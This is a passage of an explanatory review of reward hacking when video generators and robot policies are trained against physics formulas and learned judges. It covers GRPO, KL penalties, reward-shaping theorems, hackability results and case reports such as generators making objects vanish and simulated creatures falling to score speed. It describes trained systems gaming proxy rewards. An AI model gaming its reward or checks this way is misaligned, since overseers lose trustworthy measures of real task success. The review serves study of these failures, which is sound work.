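# Reward hacking under physics-based and learned rewards in video generation and robot training

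## How physics and task progress are turned into rewards

Reward hacking means raising a score that stands in for a goal without advancing the goal, or while making matters worse. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a video generator for motion that obeys Newton's laws. When they used only that reward, the generator learned to make the moving object vanish. An absent object has no acceleration, so the measured violation of Newton's laws shrank towards zero.

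Video generators first learn by imitating large collections of clips, and most robot controllers learn by imitating demonstrations. After this training, objects in generated videos still float or speed up for no reason, and robots still fail at tasks that the demonstrations cover. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which the model generates a video or attempts a task, a program or a neural network scores the result, and training pushes the model towards higher scores. Nobody can measure "physically plausible" or "the task is getting done" directly, so training maximises a proxy reward, which is a score that developers can compute and hope will track what they want.

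### Rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that scores what a model has done. The model being trained is called the policy, and training adjusts its choices to raise the expected total reward. A robot's choices are motor commands. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot policy as a probability distribution over the next few commands, given the current camera images, the robot's sense of its own joints and, optionally, an instruction in words. During training, a real or simulated robot attempts the task many times. Each attempt gets a score, and an update makes the commands from high-scoring attempts more probable and those from low-scoring attempts less so.

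*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies against neural networks that score camera images, and each training run took 5,040 attempts. Grading that many by hand would be impractical, so the scoring has to be automatic. Frequent rewards also help. A robot rewarded only when a drawer is fully open may go a long time without any reward, so developers commonly add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. One of the signals that *CriticHack* took from its simulator does this by rewarding every increment of progress towards completing the task.

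### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Most current video generators are diffusion or flow-matching models, which start from random noise and clean it up over many steps. To train a diffusion model by trial and error, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step as a decision, so generating an image becomes a series of actions instead of one. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the policy is the network's probability distribution over possible next images. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished image gets its score.

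The gain is mathematical. Nobody can compute the probability that a diffusion model will produce a given finished image, but with standard samplers each single step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance are known. Black and colleagues could therefore write the direction in which to change the network's weights $\theta$ as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big],$$

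where $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ the image at step $t$ and $r(x_0, c)$ the score of the finished image. In words: each step becomes more probable in proportion to the score that the image eventually earned. Nothing here depends on how the score comes about. One of the rewards in the original experiments was simply the size of the image as a JPEG file.

Black and colleagues worked with still images. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to video, and to flow matching as well as diffusion. A flow-matching model learns a velocity field that carries noise to data. Its usual sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same video, which leaves no variation for training to explore. The remedy is to add a little noise at each step and correct the velocity for it. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports a proof that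 the noisy process matches the deterministic one in expectation.

GRPO, the method in the titles of both works, stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, and it came to video from the training of language models. For one prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ videos, the reward scores each of them, and each video gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

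Suppose four clips of a falling ball score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes every denoising step of the last clip more probable and every step of the first less probable, with a cap on how much a single update can change. Because the advantages depend only on how the clips compare within the group, training still reinforces the highest-scoring clip when all four are bad, and the advantages would be the same if the scores were a hundred times closer together. A small, consistent error in the reward can therefore affect training as much as a large real difference in quality, if the clips differ in little else.

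Many robot policies are now diffusion models too, but they generate motor commands instead of pixels. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) trains them as a two-layer decision process. The outer layer is the robot's steps through its environment, and the inner layer is the denoising steps that produce each batch of commands. Video generators and robot policies can therefore be trained in nearly the same way, but they differ in what is scored and in whether a real or simulated world responds to the policy's choices before the score arrives.

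### The KL penalty and the direct route

Training recipes often subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the trained policy favours outputs that its starting version would rarely have produced. It is used because a reward is thought to be most reliable on the kind of behaviour its designers saw when they built it. *VGGRPO* (2026), which trains video generators for consistent geometry, uses a KL term. Xue and colleagues describe the term as a guard against over-optimising the reward but leave it out by default, because they saw little difference in performance without it. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not correct a reward that rewards the wrong behaviour.

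If the reward is a differentiable function of the pixels, a generator can also be trained without trial and error. Back-propagation traces the score back through the finished video and the denoising steps to calculate which changes to the generator's weights would raise it. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (2024) trains video generators this way, and the Newtonian reward of Le and colleagues works on the same principle. *EasyAnimate* (2024), a video generation framework, describes direct back-propagation as typically more effective and more sample-efficient than policy optimisation when a differentiable reward is available.

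Back-propagation amplifies the reward's mistakes just as efficiently, because the gradient shifts pixels towards whatever raises the score, whether or not the video improves. When EasyAnimate's developers applied two existing back-propagation methods to their model, training became unstable and the videos lost some of their motion. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) describes over-optimisation as typical of this approach. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) maps where the gradients of different rewards act in a video, and finds that networks trained on narrow preference data often produce diffuse or misplaced gradients. All three works propose remedies, which creates some incentive to present the problem as serious. However, they report it independently, and viewers can check for lost motion themselves.

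### Families of reward

The most explicit rewards are formulas on measured quantities. Le and colleagues run a frozen optical-flow network, which estimates how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next, and take that displacement $\phi_t$ as a stand-in for velocity. Under constant forces acceleration is constant, so the second difference of velocity should vanish, and the penalty is

$$\left\lVert \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

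A rule-based physics reward applies an exact Newtonian rule to a quantity that is only estimated from pixels. It covers only the physics that someone wrote into the rule. For example, a reward for constant acceleration does not check whether the video shows an object at all.

A simulated reference gives a fuller standard. PISA, an earlier training method for videos of falling objects, compares each generated clip with a simulation of the same scene. Le and colleagues describe three versions of PISA, which compare optical flow, estimated depth, or the object's outline. Someone must simulate the correct motion beforehand, and a clip can score lower for any departure from the simulation, even a physically plausible one.

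When nobody can write a formula for the reward or simulate the answer, developers train a network to score the output. These learned reward models often build on a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. VideoReward, released with the VideoAlign project, was trained on pairwise preferences to score a clip's visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. For robots, Robometer takes an instruction and frames from an execution and returns several outputs, including a probability that the task succeeded. Luo and colleagues give it eight frames and use the probability at the last one. Learned reward models can score almost any video for almost any task, but their accuracy depends on how well they generalise beyond their training data.

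Robot engineers have long written rewards by hand. In simulation, these rewards don't need images because the simulator tracks the position of every object. The simplest reward is a true-or-false check on the final state, such as whether a drawer is open by a set number of millimetres. Other rewards are graded. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, gives the example of a rule that the gripper must close within 0.25 m of the table. Closing at 0.1 m earns a positive margin and closing at 0.3 m a negative one. Closing at 0.05 m scores higher than closing at 0.2 m because it is further inside the limit.

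Finally, a reward can be based on the robot's movements instead of the scene. *EVA* (2026) does this for a generator of robot videos. It uses a frozen inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the commands that would have produced successive frames, to turn each generated video into a sequence of joint positions. EVA then computes velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from these positions, and penalises rough motion and violations of the robot's limits, without having to move a robot. This is an action-level reward, whereas the Newtonian formula, PISA's comparisons and the learned judges are video-level rewards, computed from pictures. The two levels are not fully separate, because EVA's commands are also inferred from pictures and can be wrong.

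Wan and colleagues find a trade-off across the whole field. As scores become easier to produce, earlier and more frequent, a high score becomes less informative about the task. Training needs thousands of scores, so it tends to use those that are easier to produce.

### What counts as reward hacking

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, give a formal definition. Let $J$ be the expected proxy reward. A policy hacks the reward when

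$$J(\pi_{\text{hack}}) > J(\pi_{\text{intended}}) \quad \text{while} \quad \text{TaskEval}(\pi_{\text{hack}}) \ll \text{TaskEval}(\pi_{\text{intended}}),$$

that is, when it scores higher than a policy that does what the designers meant, and does far worse at the actual task. The definition is clear, but hard to apply as it stands, because the intended policy is usually what nobody has. In practice researchers compare the policy with itself before training, or with a copy trained on a better signal.

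A bad result counts as reward hacking only if it scores well and training brought it about. If a generator draws a falling ball badly and gets a low score, the reward is working. Li and colleagues trained generators of robot videos on VideoAlign and another learned judge, UnifiedReward-Flex, and collected clips with deceptively high scores, including some that were nearly motionless. They also report that the rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training. The clips are good evidence that the judges can give bad videos high scores, but weaker evidence that optimisation drove the generators to produce such videos.

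Ordinary overfitting means that a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones, by the same yardstick. A held-out set of prompts exposes it, because the score drops there. Hacking can pass that check easily: a generator that has learned to make objects vanish can do so on prompts it has never met, and the Newtonian penalty will be small on those too. (The judge may well have overfitted to its own training data, and the policy may profit from the errors that result. In that case overfitting is a cause of the hacking and still a different thing.)

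Model exploitation is the problem closest to reward hacking. Robot policies often train in a simulator or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, typically given an action. In the failure Wan and colleagues describe, the generated rollout shows the task succeeding where the real robot would have failed. A judge that calls this rollout a success has judged the video correctly. The error is in the world model's prediction, whereas in reward hacking it is in the score. This distinction matters because a better judge will not fix a world model in which grippers pass through cups. The two problems can also occur together. Wan and colleagues cite GE-Sim 2.0, a system whose developers tested one judge on both real and generated video, found an accuracy gap of eight points and attributed it to visual artefacts from the world model.

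To show hacking, a study has to train a policy against the proxy, show that the proxy rises, and measure the goal independently of the proxy. For example, Xue and colleagues trained two still-image generators using HPS-v2.1, a network that predicts which pictures people will like, as the reward. They then tested the generators on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for.

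| Generator | HPS-v2.1 before and after | GenEval before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.239 → 0.365 | 0.421 → 0.521 |
| FLUX | 0.304 → 0.372 | 0.659 → 0.561 |

The reward and the algorithm were the same in both cases, and the proxy rose in both, but the independent measure fell only for FLUX. Whether that counts as hacking depends on the goal, because FLUX did improve if the only goal was attractive pictures. The choice of independent measure also matters. On Pick-a-Pic, another score based on human preferences between pictures, FLUX rose slightly, from 0.224 to 0.230, so a researcher who checked only that score would have found no problem.

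The plainest sign of reward hacking is a fall in task performance while the proxy reward keeps climbing, and a stall also counts. Cases where average performance improves but one kind of failure becomes more common are harder to classify. Luo and colleagues trained a robot policy to open a particular drawer, using Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening a different drawer rose by 10.9. Under a strict reading of Li and colleagues' definition, this would not be reward hacking, since the task evaluation went up. But the reward favoured a behaviour that nobody wanted, and training made that behaviour more common. Control policies with the same starting point and optimiser, trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, gained at least as much success without a clear increase in wrong drawers, so the increase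 can be attributed to Robometer's reward. Controlled experiments of this sort are new. A survey by Wan and colleagues, whose literature search closed in July 2026, described how far a policy can be optimised against a learned judge of robot behaviour as a largely undeveloped question.

Four kinds of evidence on reward hacking in video and robotics can establish different things. Theory can identify the conditions under which a reward can be exploited and the direction in which optimisation will push, but not how often real systems meet those conditions. Case reports prove that a particular exploit is possible, but they are poor evidence of frequency because people write up the striking cases. Training experiments with an independent measure come nearest to showing cause, especially when they include a control run trained on the true signal, but each covers only a few rewards, models and tasks.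 Audits on recorded video need fewer resources and cover more ground. They measure how often a judge approves of a failure, but the clips were not made to fool the judge, so Wan and colleagues warn that the results overstate how useful it would be as a reward for training a policy.

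## What theory says about when a reward can be exploited

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

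Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with the goal at the end. Each ordinary move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the reward also gives 3 points for every move toward the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat them indefinitely. If later rewards count as much as early ones, enough repetitions will earn more than the 100 points for arriving.

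The obvious repair is to take the 3 points away again when the bicycle moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and call it the potential. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Every policy that is optimal with the bonus is then optimal without it, and the reverse also holds. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy come out best, unless one assumes something more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set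 of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

The reason is a cancellation. Over an episode that visits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each state between the first and the last adds its discounted potential when the robot arrives and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so the sum telescopes to the terms for the first and last states. The last term vanishes if the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, and in an endless episode discounting shrinks it to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the policy cannot affect because it does not choose the starting state. The bonuses therefore add the same amount to every policy's total and cannot change the policies' order. In Klassen's row of positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the loop that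 had gained points loses 2 instead.

### Paying for progress

A mistake similar to the one in the bicycle example can occur in robot training, where a learned model can score progress in every camera frame. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and rises by 0.1 with each step of competent work, and that an episode ends on completion or after 100 steps. If the reward at every step is the score itself, a robot that finishes in ten steps receives 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. A robot that stops at 0.9 and stays there receives 4.5 on the way up and 0.9 on each of the remaining 91 steps, for a total of 86.4. A completion bonus would have to exceed 80.9 to make finishing the better option, and a longer time limit would raise that figure.

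If the designers reward the change in the score instead, a robot gets no reward for hovering. The robot that finishes receives a total of 1.0, and the one that stops short receives 0.9.

This simple version differs slightly from the theorem because it still rewards the score at the last frame. The theorem adds the bonus to a separate task reward and sets the final potential to zero. Under the theorem's version, suppose $\gamma$ = 0.99, the task reward for completion is 1, and the current state has potential 0.9. Finishing on the next step yields 1 from the task and −0.9 from the bonus, a total of 0.1. Hovering forever yields 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step, a discounted total of −0.9. Finishing is therefore worth exactly 1 more than hovering, the same difference as with the task reward alone.

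Potential-based bonuses don't affect the choice between policies, so without a task reward they give training nothing to improve. A designer who has only a progress score must therefore leave its final value in the sum, and any error the judge makes about the last frame then goes directly into the reward.

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward, but the task reward may be wrong. If a judge counts opening the wrong drawer as a success, shaping can help the robot open it sooner.

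It also describes the policy at the end of perfect optimisation, whereas real training stops earlier. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one without bonuses whose initial value estimates (its guesses of how much reward each action will eventually bring) include the potential. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess, which saves time if it is good. If it is bad, the learner goes to the wrong places until experience corrects the guess, and training may end before that happens.

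Finally, the cancellation works only if the number subtracted is the same as the number added. A potential that is a neural network and keeps learning while the policy trains can break this condition. Suppose the robot moves from a state that scores 0.5 to one that scores 0.7, and an update then lowers the second score to 0.6 before the robot moves back. The robot gains 0.2 on the first move and loses 0.1 on the second, so it ends where it started with a net reward of 0.1. Storing each score when it is added, and later subtracting the stored value, restores the cancellation. But if the final state's score counts towards the reward, each update still changes the robot's training objective.

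### Proxies that cannot mislead

Shaping starts from a task reward and adds to it. A learned judge or a physics formula often replaces the task reward altogether, and then the cancellation offers no protection. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a replacement is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

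$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. If there is no such pair, training can climb the proxy by any route without ever losing true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy while cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer, scores 0. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' values may also be hackable or not, depending on the size of those differences. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and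 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (true value 3).

These safe cases depend on the robot choosing its rooms without randomness. If it can act at random, the first case fails. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both the attic-and-bedroom proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

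Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. The result holds for any set of policies that contains an open subset, which means that it includes some policy along with every slight variation of it. A policy's value is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. If these frequencies are treated as coordinates, every reward function has a single direction in which the value rises fastest. When the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, a small step within the open subset can raise one value and lower the other.

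One might hope to escape by considering only policies that already do well, since a competent learner will not end up with the others. But the set of all policies within some small distance of the best score contains an open subset too, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. Finite sets are different. For a finite list of policies there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward, is not constant and is still unhackable, provided that the visit frequencies of the policies do not all lie on one line. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a 2026 paper discussed below, noticed that the original proof needs this condition.)

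The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede. It counts a pair as hackable if any behaviour has a low proxy score and a high true value, even if that behaviour is irrelevant. A robot trained to wash dishes, for example, does not need to discover how to stop climate change. Skalse and colleagues also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimisation led to hacking in five.

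Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the unhackability standard clearly too restrictive and propose a definition with a threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition in two parts. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, and hacking has occurred if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies for the goal. Experimenters can measure against the threshold because the reference can be the policy they started from. However, the definition does not cover cases where success improves but one unwanted behaviour also increases.

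A correlation, or any other average over existing behaviour, is weak evidence about the policy that training will produce. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri and colleagues (2025) for the result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. In an invented example, ordinary attempts are worth 0.2 and the judge scores them correctly, but a worthless trick scores 0.7. If the trick appears in one in 1,000 of the clips used to test the judge, the average error is only 0.0007 because the trick is so rare. A policy that learns to perform the trick every time raises its score from 0.2 to 0.7 while its true reward drops from about 0.2 to zero.

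### Errors in the world model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends Skalse and colleagues' definition to model exploitation, where the error is in the world model rather than the reward. A real and a learned transition model are exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one policy earns more reward under the real dynamics and the other earns more under the learned dynamics.

The earlier proof does not carry over, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The paper instead compares how small changes to a policy's action probabilities affect its value under each model. If some change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If no policy has such a change, the two models must rank all policies identically. So on any policy set with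 an open subset, a learned model is exploitable unless it reproduces the true ranking exactly or values every policy equally. As with rewards, considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent exploitation.

The parallel with reward hacking is incomplete because every exploitable pair of models can be turned into a hackable pair of rewards, but some hackable pairs of rewards cannot be turned into exploitable pairs of models. For example, if the reward depends only on the robot's commands and the policies ignore their observations, errors about the world don't change how the policies are ranked, but the reward can still be a bad proxy. For finite lists of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe simplified reward do not guarantee a safe simplified model, and it is not known whether other conditions would.

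An exact ranking is a lot to ask, and a developer may not care if the learned model reverses two policies of nearly equal value. The paper therefore defines a weaker failure. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each does so by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions. This is the biggest disagreement, over all states and actions, about the probability of any set of next states. The models are then safe in the weaker sense whenever the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to the planner, is at most

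$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the most that one step can earn, a worst-case error $\delta$ of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% gives 101 steps. A model therefore has to become a hundred times more accurate to support plans about ten times as long. The paper offers $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ as a rule of thumb for the safe horizon. The full formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, because two models become exploitable as soon as the horizon exceeds the limit it gives.

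The guarantee is hard to use in practice because $\delta$ is a maximum, so a world model that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong about one kind of contact between gripper and cup still has a large $\delta$. The measure is even stricter when applied literally to video. A model that always draws the cup's edge one pixel to the left of its true position assigns almost no probability to the frame that the camera will record, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the safe horizon is barely more than $1+\varepsilon$ steps. The guarantee therefore does not apply to video world models unless someone measures the error on a coarser description of the scene, though such models may still be useful for training.

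### What a KL penalty amplifies

The results so far establish whether a bad direction exists. Training with a KL penalty allows a more specific prediction. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces the trajectory $\tau$, which may be a robot's attempt or a generated video, and let $r(\tau)$ be its score. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

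where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence gives

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\Big[r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\Big] = -\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}.$$

Now divide $\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$ by its sum $Z$ over all trajectories, so that it becomes a probability distribution $\pi^*$. The right-hand side equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself:

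$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Luo and colleagues apply this formula to robots and credit it to Korbak and colleagues (2022) and Rafailov and colleagues (2023). Training multiplies each trajectory's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

When $\beta$ is large, so that optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Take any class of outcomes $c$, such as all attempts that open the wrong drawer. Its share of the total changes by a factor of about

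$$\frac{1 + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]/\beta}{1 + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]/\beta} \approx 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}.$$

Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the initial policy's average reward. A failure that scores lower than success can still become more frequent, especially if the initial policy mostly fails in clumsy ways and so has a low average. Shapira and colleagues (2026) identify the same condition for sycophancy in language models.

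A hypothetical robot succeeds in 20% of attempts, performs the right action on the wrong object in 15%, and fails in some other way in 65%. A judge scores these outcomes 0.65, 0.60 and 0.20, which is the correct order. The average score is 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.35, and successes and wrong-object failures both score well above it. At $\beta$ = 0.25 the multipliers are $e^{2.6}$ ≈ 13.5, $e^{2.4}$ ≈ 11.0 and $e^{0.8}$ ≈ 2.2. Multiplying each share by its factor gives 2.69, 1.65 and 1.45, which add up to 5.79. After rescaling, the robot succeeds in about 46.5% of attempts, picks the wrong object in 28.5% and fails in other ways in 25%. The success rate has more than doubled, but wrong-object failures have also nearly doubled, while other failures have fallen by more than half.

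How stronger optimisation changes the outcome depends on a small difference in the scores. The table compares this judge with one that swaps the two high scores, giving 0.60 to successes and 0.65 to wrong-object failures.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Success, judge favours success | Wrong object, judge favours success | Success, scores swapped | Wrong object, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
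| Before training | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 18.8% | 25.2% | 19.9% |
| 0.25 | 46.5% | 28.5% | 38.9% | 35.6% |
| 0.05 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 32.9% | 67.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

With the judge that favours success, wrong-object failures become more common until the average score reaches 0.60, the score those failures receive. They peak at almost 32% of attempts near $\beta$ = 0.14 and then decline, so in this idealised setting more optimisation eventually cures the problem. With the scores swapped, success rises and then collapses, as is typical of over-optimisation. The two judges produce similar results early in training, so someone who saw success climb from 20% to about 39% could not tell from that which judge was in use.

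The table assumes that every attempt in a class gets the same score. Real scores vary, and Luo and colleagues point out that the extremes matter more than the averages under strong optimisation. Optimisation can still end up favouring a class of failure with a modest average score if a few of its instances score higher than any success.

The formula also shows how well the penalty protects against a rare exploit, such as the earlier trick that occurs once in 1,000 attempts and scores 0.5 more than anything else. At $\beta$ = 0.25, the trick's odds rise by a factor of $e^2$ ≈ 7.4, so it still accounts for less than 1% of attempts. At $\beta$ = 0.05, the factor is $e^{10}$ ≈ 22,000, and the trick accounts for about 96%. A large enough error in the reward therefore outweighs the penalty. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a value of $\beta$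 can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards.

### From finite models to neural networks

The theorems on hackable rewards and exploitable world models assume finitely many states and actions. Camera images and joint angles do not fit this well, and a robot rarely observes the full state of its surroundings. The impossibility result also requires the set of policies to contain an open subset, which the policies a neural network can represent may not. When there are a huge number of possible images, a network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are action probabilities to set, so its policies form a thin surface in the space of all policies. The impossibility result therefore does not strictly cover neural policies. For infinite policy sets without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a safe simplified reward exists and another where the proxy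 they try is hackable. Still, it would take an unusual coincidence for the limits of a network's architecture to rule out exactly the behaviours that a reward scores wrongly, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable.

These theorems do not predict whether training will find those behaviours. Skalse and colleagues made no assumptions about the path optimisation takes, because practical reinforcement learning is unpredictable. Their guarantee is therefore strong in the rare cases where it holds, but in all other cases it gives no estimate of how likely hacking is or how bad it would be.

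The KL formula comes closer to a forecast, but it assumes that training can raise or lower the probability of each trajectory independently. A network cannot do this because its weights are shared. A change that makes one successful grasp more likely also changes how the robot approaches similar objects. Some outcomes are also linked. A robot that picks a cube by its position cannot replace its drops with correct picks if the wrong cube is in the position it favours. Finally, the formula only reweights what the initial policy already does, whereas fine-tuning also creates new behaviour. Luo and colleagues, who tested the predictions on trained robots, therefore call it a first-order description when the whole network is trained.

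Without a KL penalty, there is no $\beta$ and no fixed endpoint. The rule for weak optimisation still roughly holds, because GRPO reinforces any output that scores above the current policy's average, even if that output is a failure.

Robots and video generators are exposed to these problems to different degrees. A generator that gets one score for a finished video cannot collect a progress reward repeatedly during denoising, so it has no direct counterpart to the bicycle riding in circles. The reweighting argument applies to both, as long as training works by sampling outputs and reinforcing the better ones. Direct back-propagation can move a model towards an exploit it has never sampled, so an exploit's rarity at the start of training offers much less protection.

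## Case reports from physics engines and learned simulators

Engineers have recorded many cases in which training exploited a loophole. Some of the earliest involve virtual creatures that researchers bred in the 1990s with evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm makes varied copies of a design, scores each copy with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the best scorers. The fitness function is a proxy reward. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked mailing lists in the field for first-hand stories and chose 32 of 90 submissions for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

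Some of these stories are reward hacking, because the score measured the wrong thing. Others are model exploitation, because the simulated physics was wrong.

### Measurement at the wrong point

Karl Sims's simulated creatures of 1994 were made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. He scored walking by average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. This produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over instead of walking on legs, and some somersaulted to keep moving. The simulator handled gravity correctly. A tall body starts with potential energy, and falling turns that energy into speed. If a 4-metre tower tips over about its foot, its centre travels 2 metres sideways, which averages 0.2 metres per second over the ten seconds without any walking. A taller tower scores higher. Sims closed the loophole by letting each body settle before scoring began.

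When Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, both his original score and his correction had loopholes. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This typically produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was already high. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and some creatures did almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot, whose height now counted, swung up as the head came down.

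In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added shaping rewards, including 0.25 for a grasp. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that only a brick in the gripper could be that high. In one version they calculated the height from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to earn the reward by turning the brick over.

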